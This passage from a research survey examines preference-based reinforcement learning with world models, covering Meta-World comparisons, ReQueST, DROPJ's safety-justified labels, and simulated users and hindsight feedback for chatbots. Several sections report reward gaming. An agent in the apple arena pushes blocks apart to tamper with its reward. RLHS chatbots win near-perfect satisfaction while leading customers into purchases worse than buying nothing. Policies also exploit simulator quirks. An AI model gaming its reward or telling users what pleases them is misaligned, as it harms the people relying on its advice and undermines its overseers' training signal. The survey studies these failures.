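leaving out logarithms and the complexity of the model classes. *K* is the number of rounds and *N* the number of labelled pairs. *C*<sub>R</sub> and *C*<sub>T</sub> measure coverage, much as in the theorems for OPRL and Sim-OPRL. A corollary limits how far the policy can fall below the one that produced the log, and this limit shrinks as the data grow. The same *N* pairs supply both the transitions and the answers, so the theorem doesn't give separate prices for them.

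Wang and Zhou describe MCP as the first offline method for unknown dynamics that is both practical to compute and provably efficient when the log covers only part of the environment. The term *M* weakens this claim. It measures how much larger the altered world models' errors can be under the policies that MCP passes through during training than on the log. The first of these policies picks actions uniformly at random. A log can cover the best policy well but this random policy badly, in which case *M* may be very large. The theorem also sets λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> using coverage factors that nobody can measure.

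The working version also differs from the theory. Its imagined rollouts are typically only two steps long, and an extra term keeps the policy close to logged actions.

### Against model-free methods

Wang and Zhou compare MCP with five other methods on eight Meta-World tasks, using logs from agents that succeeded about half the time. These logs avoid the problem with D4RL because training on them with random or constant rewards leads to poor policies. The paper's introduction mentions real human feedback, but according to its appendix the labels come from the true reward, with close pairs marked as equal.

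Two of the baselines are model-free and learn a separate reward model. MR uses an ordinary reward model and trains its policy with implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm. The reward model in Preference Transformer (PT) is a transformer that takes earlier steps into account.

Two other methods are model-free and learn directly from comparisons. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) trains a value function by applying the Bradley-Terry loss to the rewards it implies. The implied reward for each step is the value of the action minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) trains the policy to act more like the preferred segments than the rejected ones.

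The remaining baseline, APPO, is a 2025 method that trains its policy against pessimistic value estimates. Wang and Zhou call it model-based, but the components they list are value and policy networks, with no world model.

The table gives success rates in per cent with 1,000 comparisons.

| Task | MR | PT | IPL | DPPO | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 8.5 | 18.3 | 36.7 | 3.2 | 59.0 | 62.9 |
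| The same with a wall | 0.5 | 2.1 | 14.1 | 0.3 | 63.0 | 69.7 |
| Box Close | 27.0 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 34.2 | 10.5 |
| Sweep | 87.5 | 29.1 | 38.3 | 8.7 | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| Sweep Into | 26.0 | 20.3 | 30.4 | 23.3 | 18.2 | 34.1 |
| Dial Turn | 69.4 | 68.8 | 43.9 | 36.4 | 81.4 | 48.4 |
| Drawer Open | 98.4 | 95.3 | 28.5 | 36.5 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Lever Pull | 89.0 | 72.9 | 40.4 | 8.5 | 77.0 | 83.3 |
| Average | 50.8 | 38.6 | 29.9 | 15.8 | 56.1 | 53.6 |

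Wang and Zhou's conclusion that MCP has the best mean performance holds for average rank, but APPO has a higher average success rate. With 500 comparisons, the average success rates are 53.9 for APPO, 49.2 for MR (the plainest model-free method) and 48.7 for MCP. Ranks also don't reflect the size of the differences. With 1,000 comparisons, MCP leads MR by 0.7 points on Drawer Open and trails it by 67 on Sweep.

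MCP and MR fail on different tasks. MR almost never presses the button, and MCP rarely manages to sweep or to close the box. A world model clearly helps on some logs, but these results don't show that it would reliably help on a new task.

Of the methods that learn directly from comparisons, IPL did better. It beat MR on both button tasks and on Sweep Into, and it beat MCP on Sweep, with either number of comparisons. DPPO's best scores were about 36%, on Dial Turn and Drawer Open. However, these tables come from a paper on a competing method, and Wang and Zhou took the baseline scores from earlier papers. Each MCP score averages only three runs, and the standard deviations in the table reach 25 points.

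Implicit Q-learning with the true reward averaged 86.1% on the same logs. MR trains its policy with the same algorithm, so most of its 35-point loss probably comes from the learned reward. A better world model wouldn't recover that loss directly.

The choice of weights also affects the comparison. On Drawer Open, MCP scored 99.1% with λ<sub>2</sub> at 0.03 and 80.1% with λ<sub>2</sub> at 1. On Sweep Into, its scores ranged from 20.8% to 34.1%, and the best weight was 0.1. For both tasks, the main table reports the best score from these sensitivity tests. Wang and Zhou call the method fairly insensitive to the weights, but a user with only logged data couldn't run these tests to find the best weights.

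MCP did better on two simulated bodies with many more joints and measurements, with a return 9% higher than MR's on Humanoid and 14% higher on Ant. These returns were still only 65% and 74% of those achieved with the true reward. On Lever Pull, the method made little progress without the penalty for altering either the reward model or the world model. This agrees with the results for Sim-OPRL, where pessimism was also important.

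Wang and Zhou also tested the effect of wrong answers, which the tests of MoP-RL and UBP2 did not cover. They flipped a growing share of the labels on Drawer Open, where MCP and MR do about equally well with correct labels. Both got worse, but MCP more slowly. The world model may not be the reason, since MCP is also cautious about its reward model and MR is not. Testing a model-free method with the same caution about reward would have separated the two explanations.

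The extra computation is modest. On one graphics processor, 100,000 training steps took 33.5 minutes with MCP, 36.8 with APPO and 22.7 with MR. MCP spent 24.2 of its 33.5 minutes altering the models and evaluating the policy in them. Very short imagined rollouts keep this time down. The finished policy also doesn't have to plan before each action, as UBP2 does while collecting comparisons.

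## Experiments in which people judge imagined behaviour

Most of the comparisons in the experiments so far came from synthetic labellers, which don't need to see anything, whereas a person has to judge from pictures. A world model's pictures may be blurred or show a movement that the robot can't make, and the person may not notice. Only experiments with people can show how much this matters.

Another reason to use people is that a simulator's reward function scores the simulator's own states, and a frame generated by a world model has no corresponding simulator state. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for using real labellers in a car-racing game in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*.

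### ReQueST and its simulated users

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the example of a mobile robot driving into a ditch. A model-free learner has to reach the ditch before anyone can tell it that ditches are bad. With a world model, a person can label imagined behaviour in which the robot drives into a ditch instead. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea into a method called ReQueST.

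ReQueST first trains a world model on random behaviour in the real environment. It then searches for imagined rollouts that would be worth asking about, and the person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. (Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons would work too.) Once the person is satisfied, a planner uses both models to act. The search looks for the rollout τ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

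where *p* is the probability that the world model gives to the rollout, and *J* measures how useful the question would be. ReQueST uses four versions of *J*. One favours rollouts on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and another favours rollouts unlike any that the person has labelled. A third favours high predicted reward, which brings up behaviour that the reward model overrates. The last favours low predicted reward, because unsafe behaviour is otherwise rare in the data. A large λ keeps the rollouts realistic, while λ = 0 lets the search ignore the world model's dynamics.

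The tests used simulated users and three random seeds. In a navigation task, the agent started in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during the test. In two baselines, users judged only behaviour that the agent had carried out. These baselines never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

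This result gives little evidence about learned world models, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics of the navigation task by hand. They also set λ to 0, so a question could be about a jump from the start to any point in the square. The test therefore shows the value of asking about places the program hasn't visited. When the test started in the same corner as training, ReQueST did as well as the baselines or worse.

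Car Racing, a video game seen from above, is a better test because ReQueST had to learn the dynamics from images. ReQueST beat both baselines there, mainly because the baselines' questions were repetitive and rarely showed the car leaving the road. Dropping the low-reward questions hurt ReQueST most. Rollouts that strictly followed the world model also worked better than those that followed it less closely.

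### ReQueST with paid contractors

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with people. The agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate, without falling off the edge.

Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the arena by keyboard, which produced about 10 million frames for the world model. One contractor then spent ten hours giving feedback on imagined clips by drawing reward sketches, which are mouse-drawn curves that show how good each moment is. Collecting data for the world model therefore took 160 hours of human time, 16 times as much as giving feedback for the reward model.

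The trained ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A model-free agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were contractors' mistakes while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording with a fall, retrained the world model and collected new sketches. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, so training the world model didn't require examples of falls.

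In a second arena, the distance between two movable blocks set the model-free agent's reward. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and barely attempted the task, while ReQueST's agent pursued the apples. Much of ReQueST's advantage comes from having a reward that the agent can't tamper with. A model-free agent trained on human feedback might have had the same advantage, but neither arena included one as a baseline.

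More sketches would probably not have helped much, since performance levelled off after about 250 of the 700, but the world model's predictions improved steadily with more recordings. Rahtz and colleagues describe collecting the data as extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness because the interface lagged.

### DROPJ: driving inside the world model

ReQueST's search for useful questions is slow. DROPJ, the method of Kazantzidis and colleagues, has a person produce the imagined behaviour instead. On Car Racing, it works as follows.

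1. A world model trains on 600 recordings of people driving in the real game, each 1,000 steps long. Most of the driving is careful, but some of it deliberately leaves the road.
2. A person drives inside the world model with the arrow keys for ten episodes of about 30 seconds. They explore freely and leave the road on purpose.
3. The program picks random pairs of 20-step clips from this driving. For each pair, it asks whether the first clip is safe, whether the second is safe and, only if both are, which is better.
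4. The reward model trains on the answers. A planner then drives the real car, trying 15 action sequences at a time and planning again after every four steps.

The safety questions provide a reason for the preference, which Kazantzidis and colleagues call a justification. If only one clip is safe, the training label gives it a 100% chance of being preferred. If both are safe, the label gives the preferred clip a 75% chance, and if both are unsafe, it treats them as equal.

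In the paper, one person did the original labelling and a second repeated it as a check. The times below are for the original labeller, up to the best version of each method.

| | ReQueST | DROPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in the world model | none | 5 min |
| Waiting for generated clips | 242 min | none |
| Answering questions | 102 min | 66 min |

ReQueST took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate each of its 75 clips. Counting this as waiting time assumes that the person stays at the computer throughout, which isn't necessary. Rahtz and colleagues generated their 200 optimised clips in a single batch, so the contractor could have done something else in the meantime. MoP-RL avoids a separate search by reusing candidates from its planner. Even excluding the waiting time, DROPJ was still faster than ReQueST, taking 71 minutes compared with 102.

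Neither column includes the recordings, which Kazantzidis and colleagues assume are already available. At 30 seconds per episode, 600 recordings would take five hours of driving, more than four times as long as everything else the person does for DROPJ. Training the world model took another ten hours on one graphics processor. As with MoP-RL's exploration, this time is easier to justify if many users share the world model or if the recordings already exist.

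Kazantzidis and colleagues tested the driving step on its own by giving ReQueST's type of labels to clips that the person had driven. These clips were more varied than ReQueST's, and the trained car earned more reward, but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The car drove on the grass about as often as with ReQueST. The evidence for the time saved is therefore stronger than the evidence for better driving.

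Replacing the labels with comparisons made a clearer difference. A comparison took about 7 seconds and a label under 2. But with more than 20 minutes of feedback, every version that used comparisons drove considerably better for the same amount of the person's time. Asking about safety added less than a second per question.

### Speed against safety

*Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, an earlier conference paper by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues on the same experiments, reports the effect of changing the two label weights. Its figures are averages over ten test drives of 1,000 steps.

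| Weight when both clips are safe | Weight when one is unsafe | Return | Steps on grass or kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 63 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2,034 | 11 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1,986 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1,332 | 117 |

A model-free agent with access to the true reward reached a return of about 2,800, but it spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. DROPJ with its standard weights (0.75 and 1) earned 75% of that return and stayed on the road, slowing down carefully for turns. With equal weights, the car drove faster but cut corners. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that equal weights would suit a race and the standard weights would suit a city centre.

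They count no unsafe steps during DROPJ's training because all of it happens inside the world model, but the recordings in step 1 include real driving on grass. Rahtz and colleagues used a fairer measure by counting their contractors' falls.

The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain why the weights matter so much. For a label μ, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two clips' total rewards is

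$$R_1 - R_2 = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

A label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 1.1 and a label of 0.9 to a gap of 2.2. A label of 1 puts no limit on the gap, as with the error-free answers described earlier. With the standard weights, the reward model can therefore penalise leaving the road far more than it rewards any gain in speed. Lowering the safety weight to 0.9 limits that penalty, which probably explains much of the collapse in the last row.

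Kazantzidis and colleagues also offer a proof that reward models trained this way prioritise safety. The proof shows that, when the reward model does not clearly favour either option, an answer about safety changes it more than an ordinary answer does. This holds for a single comparison, but the final behaviour also depends on the number of answers of each kind, the world model and the planner, so the measured results are better evidence than the proof.

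On a harder track with potholes and other cars, the person names the most serious problem in the pair, and each problem has its own weight. Lowering the weight for grass from 1 to 0.98 produced a car that hit no other cars and very few potholes, but drove on the grass more often. Lowering the weight for other cars to 0.98 led to more collisions, as expected, and to more potholes being hit, because a collision often pushed the car into one. This small change matters because, by the formula above, it replaces an unlimited gap with one of 3.9. The person spent nearly four hours answering 1,500 questions for this track, and training the world model took 42 hours.

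### How reliable the answers were

The second labeller answered the same 600 questions as the first. Both skipped 172 of them, and one or the other skipped another 38. Among the questions both answered, they disagreed on 2% of those that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of those with two safe clips. The disagreements over safe clips were mostly about debatable cases such as zigzag driving. A car trained on the second labeller's answers earned almost the same return (2,086) and also stayed off the grass, though it drove slightly closer to the edge. The second labeller had treated borderline clips as mostly safe.

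DROPJ tolerated random answers about style much better than random answers about safety. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers on pairs where both clips were safe, DROPJ lost a little return and kept the car on the road, while the versions without safety questions got much worse. When they corrupted answers that involved an unsafe clip, DROPJ still worked to some extent at 10% but failed beyond 15%. Most of this difference comes from the labels, since a wrong answer about two safe clips can only move the label between 0.25 and 0.75.

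This protection doesn't require a world model, because people can judge the safety of real clips too. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of ordinary simulated driving, along with reasons such as "safe clearance". Adding the learned reward to a programmed one raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. That gain combines the effects of the preferences and the reasons, so it doesn't show how much the reasons contributed.

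The labellers were two people following the same rules, so the results show that judging imagined clips is feasible, but not how often an ordinary user would miss a fault or apply the rules differently. The significance tests compare test drives of the best car from each method, so they account for chance variation between drives but not for differences between labellers or training runs. DROPJ also has no model-free baseline that learns from comparisons of real clips, so the experiments don't show whether the world model reduced the number of answers people had to give.

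### What people compare

Most of the methods so far assume that people compare total reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, consider two alternatives. One is regret, which here means how far a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

*V*\*(*s*) is the value of state *s* under the best policy, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in that state and following the best policy afterwards. The other alternative is the change in expected return, which is the segment's total reward plus *V*\* at its end minus *V*\* at its start.

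In one example, a vehicle receives a reward of −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the goal. Two clips start ten moves from the goal. In clip A, the vehicle drives three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2. In clip B, it drives three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. Someone who compares total reward would choose A 73% of the time. But the vehicle ends six moves further from the goal in A than in B, and the coin offsets only one of those moves, so A's regret is 5 and B's is 0. Someone who compares regret would choose B 99% of the time.

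Without randomness, regret and the change in expected return rank segments identically. When outcomes are random, the rankings can differ. If a vehicle recklessly enters a tunnel with a random exit and happens to come out beside the goal, the outcome is excellent, and only regret penalizes the decision.

According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a 2022 study found that regret described people's preferences better than total reward did, and led to learned rewards that matched people's goals more closely. A program that assumes the wrong rule for how people form preferences can learn the wrong task. A related problem arose in the apple experiment, where Rahtz and colleagues told the contractor to draw the curve higher as the agent got closer to an apple. The curve therefore described how promising a position was. Using it as a reward would have taught the agent to stand beside an apple forever,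 so they had to program a bonus of 100 for when a nearby apple disappears.

Computing regret requires *V*\* and *Q*\*, which depend on the environment's dynamics as well as the reward, and which change whenever the reward model does. A program could use a world model to recompute them. This is a reason to have one, but not a decisive one, because contrastive preference learning assumes that preferences reflect regret and trains the policy directly, without computing these values separately. A world model can also introduce a mismatch, because a person estimates what will happen after a clip from their own knowledge, while the program uses its learned dynamics. The two estimates may differ greatly if, for example, the clip shows a robot passing through a wall.

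DROPJ's rules avoid some of the cases in which total reward and regret conflict. If one clip shows the car returning from the grass to the road and the other shows it leaving the road, the labeller skips the question because both clips are unsafe. Someone comparing regret would clearly prefer the first clip, because steering back is the right decision. Skipping the question loses that preference, though a good planner may work out how to return once it has learned that grass is bad.

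The two clips in a DROPJ question also usually start in different places, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume a shared starting state. A car approaching a sharp bend can't cover as much ground as one on a straight road, so DROPJ's labeller also gives credit for difficult turns. A world model could remove this complication by starting both clips from the same state.

Researchers can also change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed some participants the total reward or regret of each segment and trained others to apply one of the rules. Both groups then followed the intended rule closely. Showing the totals isn't usable in practice, because it requires the true reward. Training was less successful when people then moved to a new task. Those trained on one of the rules no longer followed it at all, possibly because of fatigue. Rewording the question helped only with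 some rules in some settings.

### Blurred and wrong frames

Rahtz and colleagues consider high-quality rollouts necessary for meaningful feedback, and they trained their world model to predict several steps ahead so that long clips would stay coherent. In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues found that their search for informative questions produced incomprehensible clips, so they had to start the search from real frames and restrict it further. Their users were simulated, so the results don't show how a person would have answered the stranger questions.

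In DROPJ, bad frames changed the answers. Some of the 172 questions that both labellers skipped showed things the world model had hallucinated, while others were merely ambiguous. For some questions, only one of the two labellers thought the fault was serious enough to skip. The harder track needed more questions partly because the labeller had to skip more of them.

Skipping is better than guessing, but it removes answers about the situations that the world model predicts worst. The planner can still imagine those situations later, and the reward model will then have to extrapolate.

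Blur also affected the questions that the labeller did answer. The true reward in Car Racing depends on reaching new patches of road, which were hard to make out in the imagined frames. To apply ReQueST's labels, the labeller had to infer progress from clues such as whether the car was accelerating or a bend was getting closer. Deciding which of two cars went further is easier, which may partly explain why comparisons did better than labels.

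Kazantzidis and colleagues also repeated the driving and the comparisons with a world model trained on only 25 recordings. This model could barely reproduce turns, but the car still drove fairly well, especially with the safety questions. With ten recordings, the car could hardly drive at all. The planner used the same degraded world model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of worse pictures from the effect of worse plans. A direct test would replay the same actions in the real game and in the world model, and ask people to compare both versions.

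### Towards physical robots

ReQueST, its 3D version and DROPJ were all tested in simulators, so even the "real" recordings came from a game. Rahtz and colleagues name robotics as the main open question, and Kazantzidis and colleagues propose a robot navigating a laboratory as a next step. Someone would then have to make the recordings by steering the robot by remote control, which is slower and harder to divide among twenty contractors. Some tasks, such as helicopter aerobatics, would need experts. Large pre-trained world models might reduce the work for each robot, but they are also expensive to train. Kazantzidis and colleagues cite V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of video and still needed further training on robot data.

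Physical tasks can also lack a stage before failure that people can mark as bad. In the apple arena, contractors could mark the area near the edge as bad, so the agent learned to turn back in time. But when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor, the cup is safe until the grip opens. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording drops with plastic cups instead, in the hope that the world model's predictions carry over to porcelain.

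## Language models: simulated users and consequences as world models

Chatbot developers rely heavily on preference-based learning, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its ordinary form, people compare two replies to the same prompt and the chatbot learns from their choices. Unlike a robot, a chatbot trained this way does not need a world model.

### Why single replies need no world model

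A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the usual way to treat this as reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the reply so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. In the notation of policy iteration, *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is 1 for this next state and 0 for every other, so the transitions are known before training starts. The program can also return to any point in a reply and try another continuation, an ability that preference-based policy iteration required in 2012.

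Only the preferences are left to learn. In standard RLHF, a reward model scores finished replies and the policy trains on the scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and compares the policy π with a fixed reference model π<sub>ref</sub>. For a prompt *x* and replies *y*₁ and *y*₂, it uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the following quantity in place of total reward:

$$d_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

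The constant β sets how much a change in probability counts. Both probabilities come directly from the two language models, so the formula requires no predictions about the outside world.

### Conversations and tools

In a conversation, the policy writes only part of the text. *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of test tasks for language models, includes a car sale in which the policy writes the seller's words and the environment writes the buyer's. For agents that use tools, *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) describes the next state as a combination of the old state, the action and the environment's feedback. Of these, only the feedback is unknown, and it may decide the outcome, as when a buyer walks away or a program returns an error.

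One way around this is to treat each turn of a recorded conversation as a separate single-reply problem. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) argues that this is short-sighted. Suppose someone asks for a speech without naming the occasion. A person comparing single replies may prefer a finished speech to the question "What is it for?", even though the question would lead to a better speech one turn later.

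During training, a language model can often use real tools, such as a calculator or a code interpreter. A simulated tool is more useful when a call is slow, costs money or can't be undone, as with booking a flight. Conversations with people are always slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. This simulated user is a world model because it predicts the next user turn, and a conversation with it is an imagined rollout.

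### Simulating the consequences of advice

A conversation may also end before anyone can tell whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens next and showed it to the evaluator before asking for a comparison, so that the judgement would be better informed. ReQueST also has people judge imagined behaviour, but its purpose was to avoid dangerous exploration.

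Their main test is an online shop with three products. The chatbot sees a table of prices and features, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying nothing gives a utility of 0 and buying a product without the required feature gives −1. Otherwise, the utility is the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 gives 0.77.

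Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, generated the training data by playing the customer, simulating the outcome and comparing two shops' chatbots. The simulated customer chose between the chatbots after the conversations with immediate feedback, while with partial hindsight it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and used them to train smaller models with either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on a reward model.

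The table shows results with simulated customers for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 trained with PPO. Satisfaction and utility both run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. Even the smaller, less accurate world model corrected most of this problem.

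Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots, each with 100 people. Both were versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 trained with DPO. Participants chose what to ask from a short menu, received pre-written answers, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
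|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome are almost the same, so people couldn't tell from the conversation which chatbot served them better. The differences in the other three rows are far larger than chance would explain, although the participants were spending imaginary money to meet requirements that the researchers gave them.

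The labels for these chatbots came from a language model rather than people. As a check, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. This is encouraging, but if the true rate of agreement were 80%, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing the same result.

### The claim about misalignment

Liang and colleagues claim that ordinary RLHF can cause severe, systematic misalignment. They argue that the value of advice depends on what happens when someone acts on it. An evaluator who hasn't seen the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot's own words influence the prediction. Training therefore favours replies that raise the evaluator's expectations, whether or not the replies are true. If a world model supplies the outcome without reading the conversation, a false claim no longer improves the feedback. They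 argue that this works even with an inaccurate world model, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user.

That last step seems too strong to me as a general rule, because the errors can still depend on what the customer buys. If the world model overestimates one brand's battery life, training will favour recommending that brand, which is ordinary model exploitation. The result with the 7B world model is reassuring, but that model only had to simulate whether a product had a listed feature. Predicting whether someone will still like a course or a laptop after a year is much harder.

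Liang and colleagues also prove that showing a person a longer stretch of consequences brings their answers closer to those of someone who has seen them all. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards left out total at most about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.1 after 43. The proof covers the effect of cutting the consequences short, but not errors in the world model's predictions.

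The experiments also include no evaluator who reads the product table before comparing the conversations. Checking the claims against the table might have removed many of the false ones without any simulation.

Partial hindsight can also miss failures, because customers learn only about the product they bought. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot recommended a $950 dishwasher as the only suitable one, although a $770 one also had them. The customer got what they asked for and had no reason to complain. Full hindsight, which reveals every product's features, would show the customer that the cheaper dishwasher was suitable too.

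### Training against a simulated user

In the shop, the world model improves the feedback. It can also supply the conversations that a policy trains on, and then its realism matters more. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small chatbot, varying only the simulated user. Some simulators were a 14-billion-parameter language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model further trained on the user's side of about 269,000 real conversations.

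Each training conversation had up to five user turns. Two other language models then scored it from 0 to 10, so the training signal was a score rather than a comparison. People compared replies only in the test, where 283 participants worked on a piece of writing with two chatbots side by side and picked the better reply at every turn.

The chatbot trained with the simplest role-playing user won 50.6% of its comparisons against the untrained original, which is no measurable improvement. The chatbot trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the role-play-trained chatbot. Better role-playing, such as giving the simulator a random personality like "impatient", helped somewhat on an automated benchmark. Using a larger model helped significantly only when the simulator was fine-tuned. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently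 without writing more like a real user.

### Signs that policies learn the simulator's quirks

Suh and colleagues also tested each chatbot with simulators it hadn't trained with. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please.

| Simulated user at the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned user |
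|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user from training | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained chatbots score the same when tested with the role-playing user, but with a new user simulator built from separate conversations, the chatbot trained with the role-playing user scores almost 10 points lower than the other. A developer who tested that chatbot only with the role-playing user would have seen a 20-point gain, although people noticed no improvement.

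This could be because the policy learned tricks that work only on its training partner, or because it had too little practice with vague or difficult users. The scores don't separate these explanations, but lack of practice probably accounts for part of the gap, since the gap to a chatbot trained with the fine-tuned user grew as conversations with that user got longer.

Other measurements show that simulated users differ from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 29% of people's turns were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and that the simulated users were more uniformly polite. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how such differences affect an agent's success on a customer-service benchmark that involves tools. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading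 language models played the user. With simulators built specifically to imitate users, its success rate was within about 10 points of the rate with real users.

Phan and colleagues then trained agents against their own simulator, which had learned habits such as withholding a requirement or changing it midway. Across eight environments and nine unfamiliar simulated users, these agents averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and they did better with all nine users. Training used task rewards instead of comparisons. The trained agents also never interacted with real people, so the evaluation would have missed any weakness common to all the simulators.

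Comparisons can also provide the training signal in simulated dialogue. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) builds pairs of utterances from scores on several aspects of coaching and keeps only the pairs in which one utterance clearly dominates the other. This avoids weighting the aspects against each other, but the quality of the comparisons still depends on the quality of the scores.

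### Against training on real conversations

Training with a simulated user has to work better than training directly on real conversations, which needs no world model. For the direct method, Suh and colleagues cut recorded conversations into single turns, had the chatbot write the next reply, and used the same judges and learning algorithm.

On WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests, the chatbot trained on single turns met 61.0% of the checklist items, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user met 61.5%. The two were also about equal in direct comparisons, where the single-turn chatbot won 49.3% of the time. The single-turn chatbot won between 57% and 63% of the time against each chatbot trained with a role-playing user, so on this benchmark, training with a poor world model gave worse results than training without one.

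WildBench favours single-turn training because it tests one reply to a fixed conversation. In full conversations with five simulated users, the chatbot trained with the fine-tuned user beat the single-turn chatbot by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100, but that test probably favours training with a simulator. The study with people would have been the fairest comparison, but it didn't include the single-turn chatbot.

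The fine-tuned simulator also added a training step that single-turn training avoids. This step took 120 GPU-hours on A100s and needed the same kind of real conversations that the simpler method uses directly. None of these experiments measured how many human comparisons a simulated user saves.

### How far the analogy with robotics goes

Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function, much like the dynamics in a robot's world model. The comparison is useful because in both cases a policy can do well in the model and badly outside it. But it is limited, because a robot's dynamics don't indicate how well the task is being done, whereas a user's reply, such as "No, shorter", often both continues the conversation and gives feedback on it.

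A language model may be a sound source of comparisons but a poor world model, because judging for users and predicting their behavior are different skills. *AutoSim* (2026) found that a language model could rank search systems in close agreement with assessors from NIST, the US standards institute. When the same kind of model simulated a search user, it wrote 37.5 words per message, against 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never retrieved the same passages as theirs.

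Suh and colleagues trained their simulator on conversations between people and older chatbots, so its predictions may get worse as the new policy changes how conversations go. They suggest either starting from a real conversation and simulating only a few turns, much as MBPO does with short imagined rollouts, or collecting new conversations and retraining the simulator. Both remedies come from robotics and remain untested in their setting. Short simulations would limit the errors, but they might also end before the benefit of a clarifying question appears.
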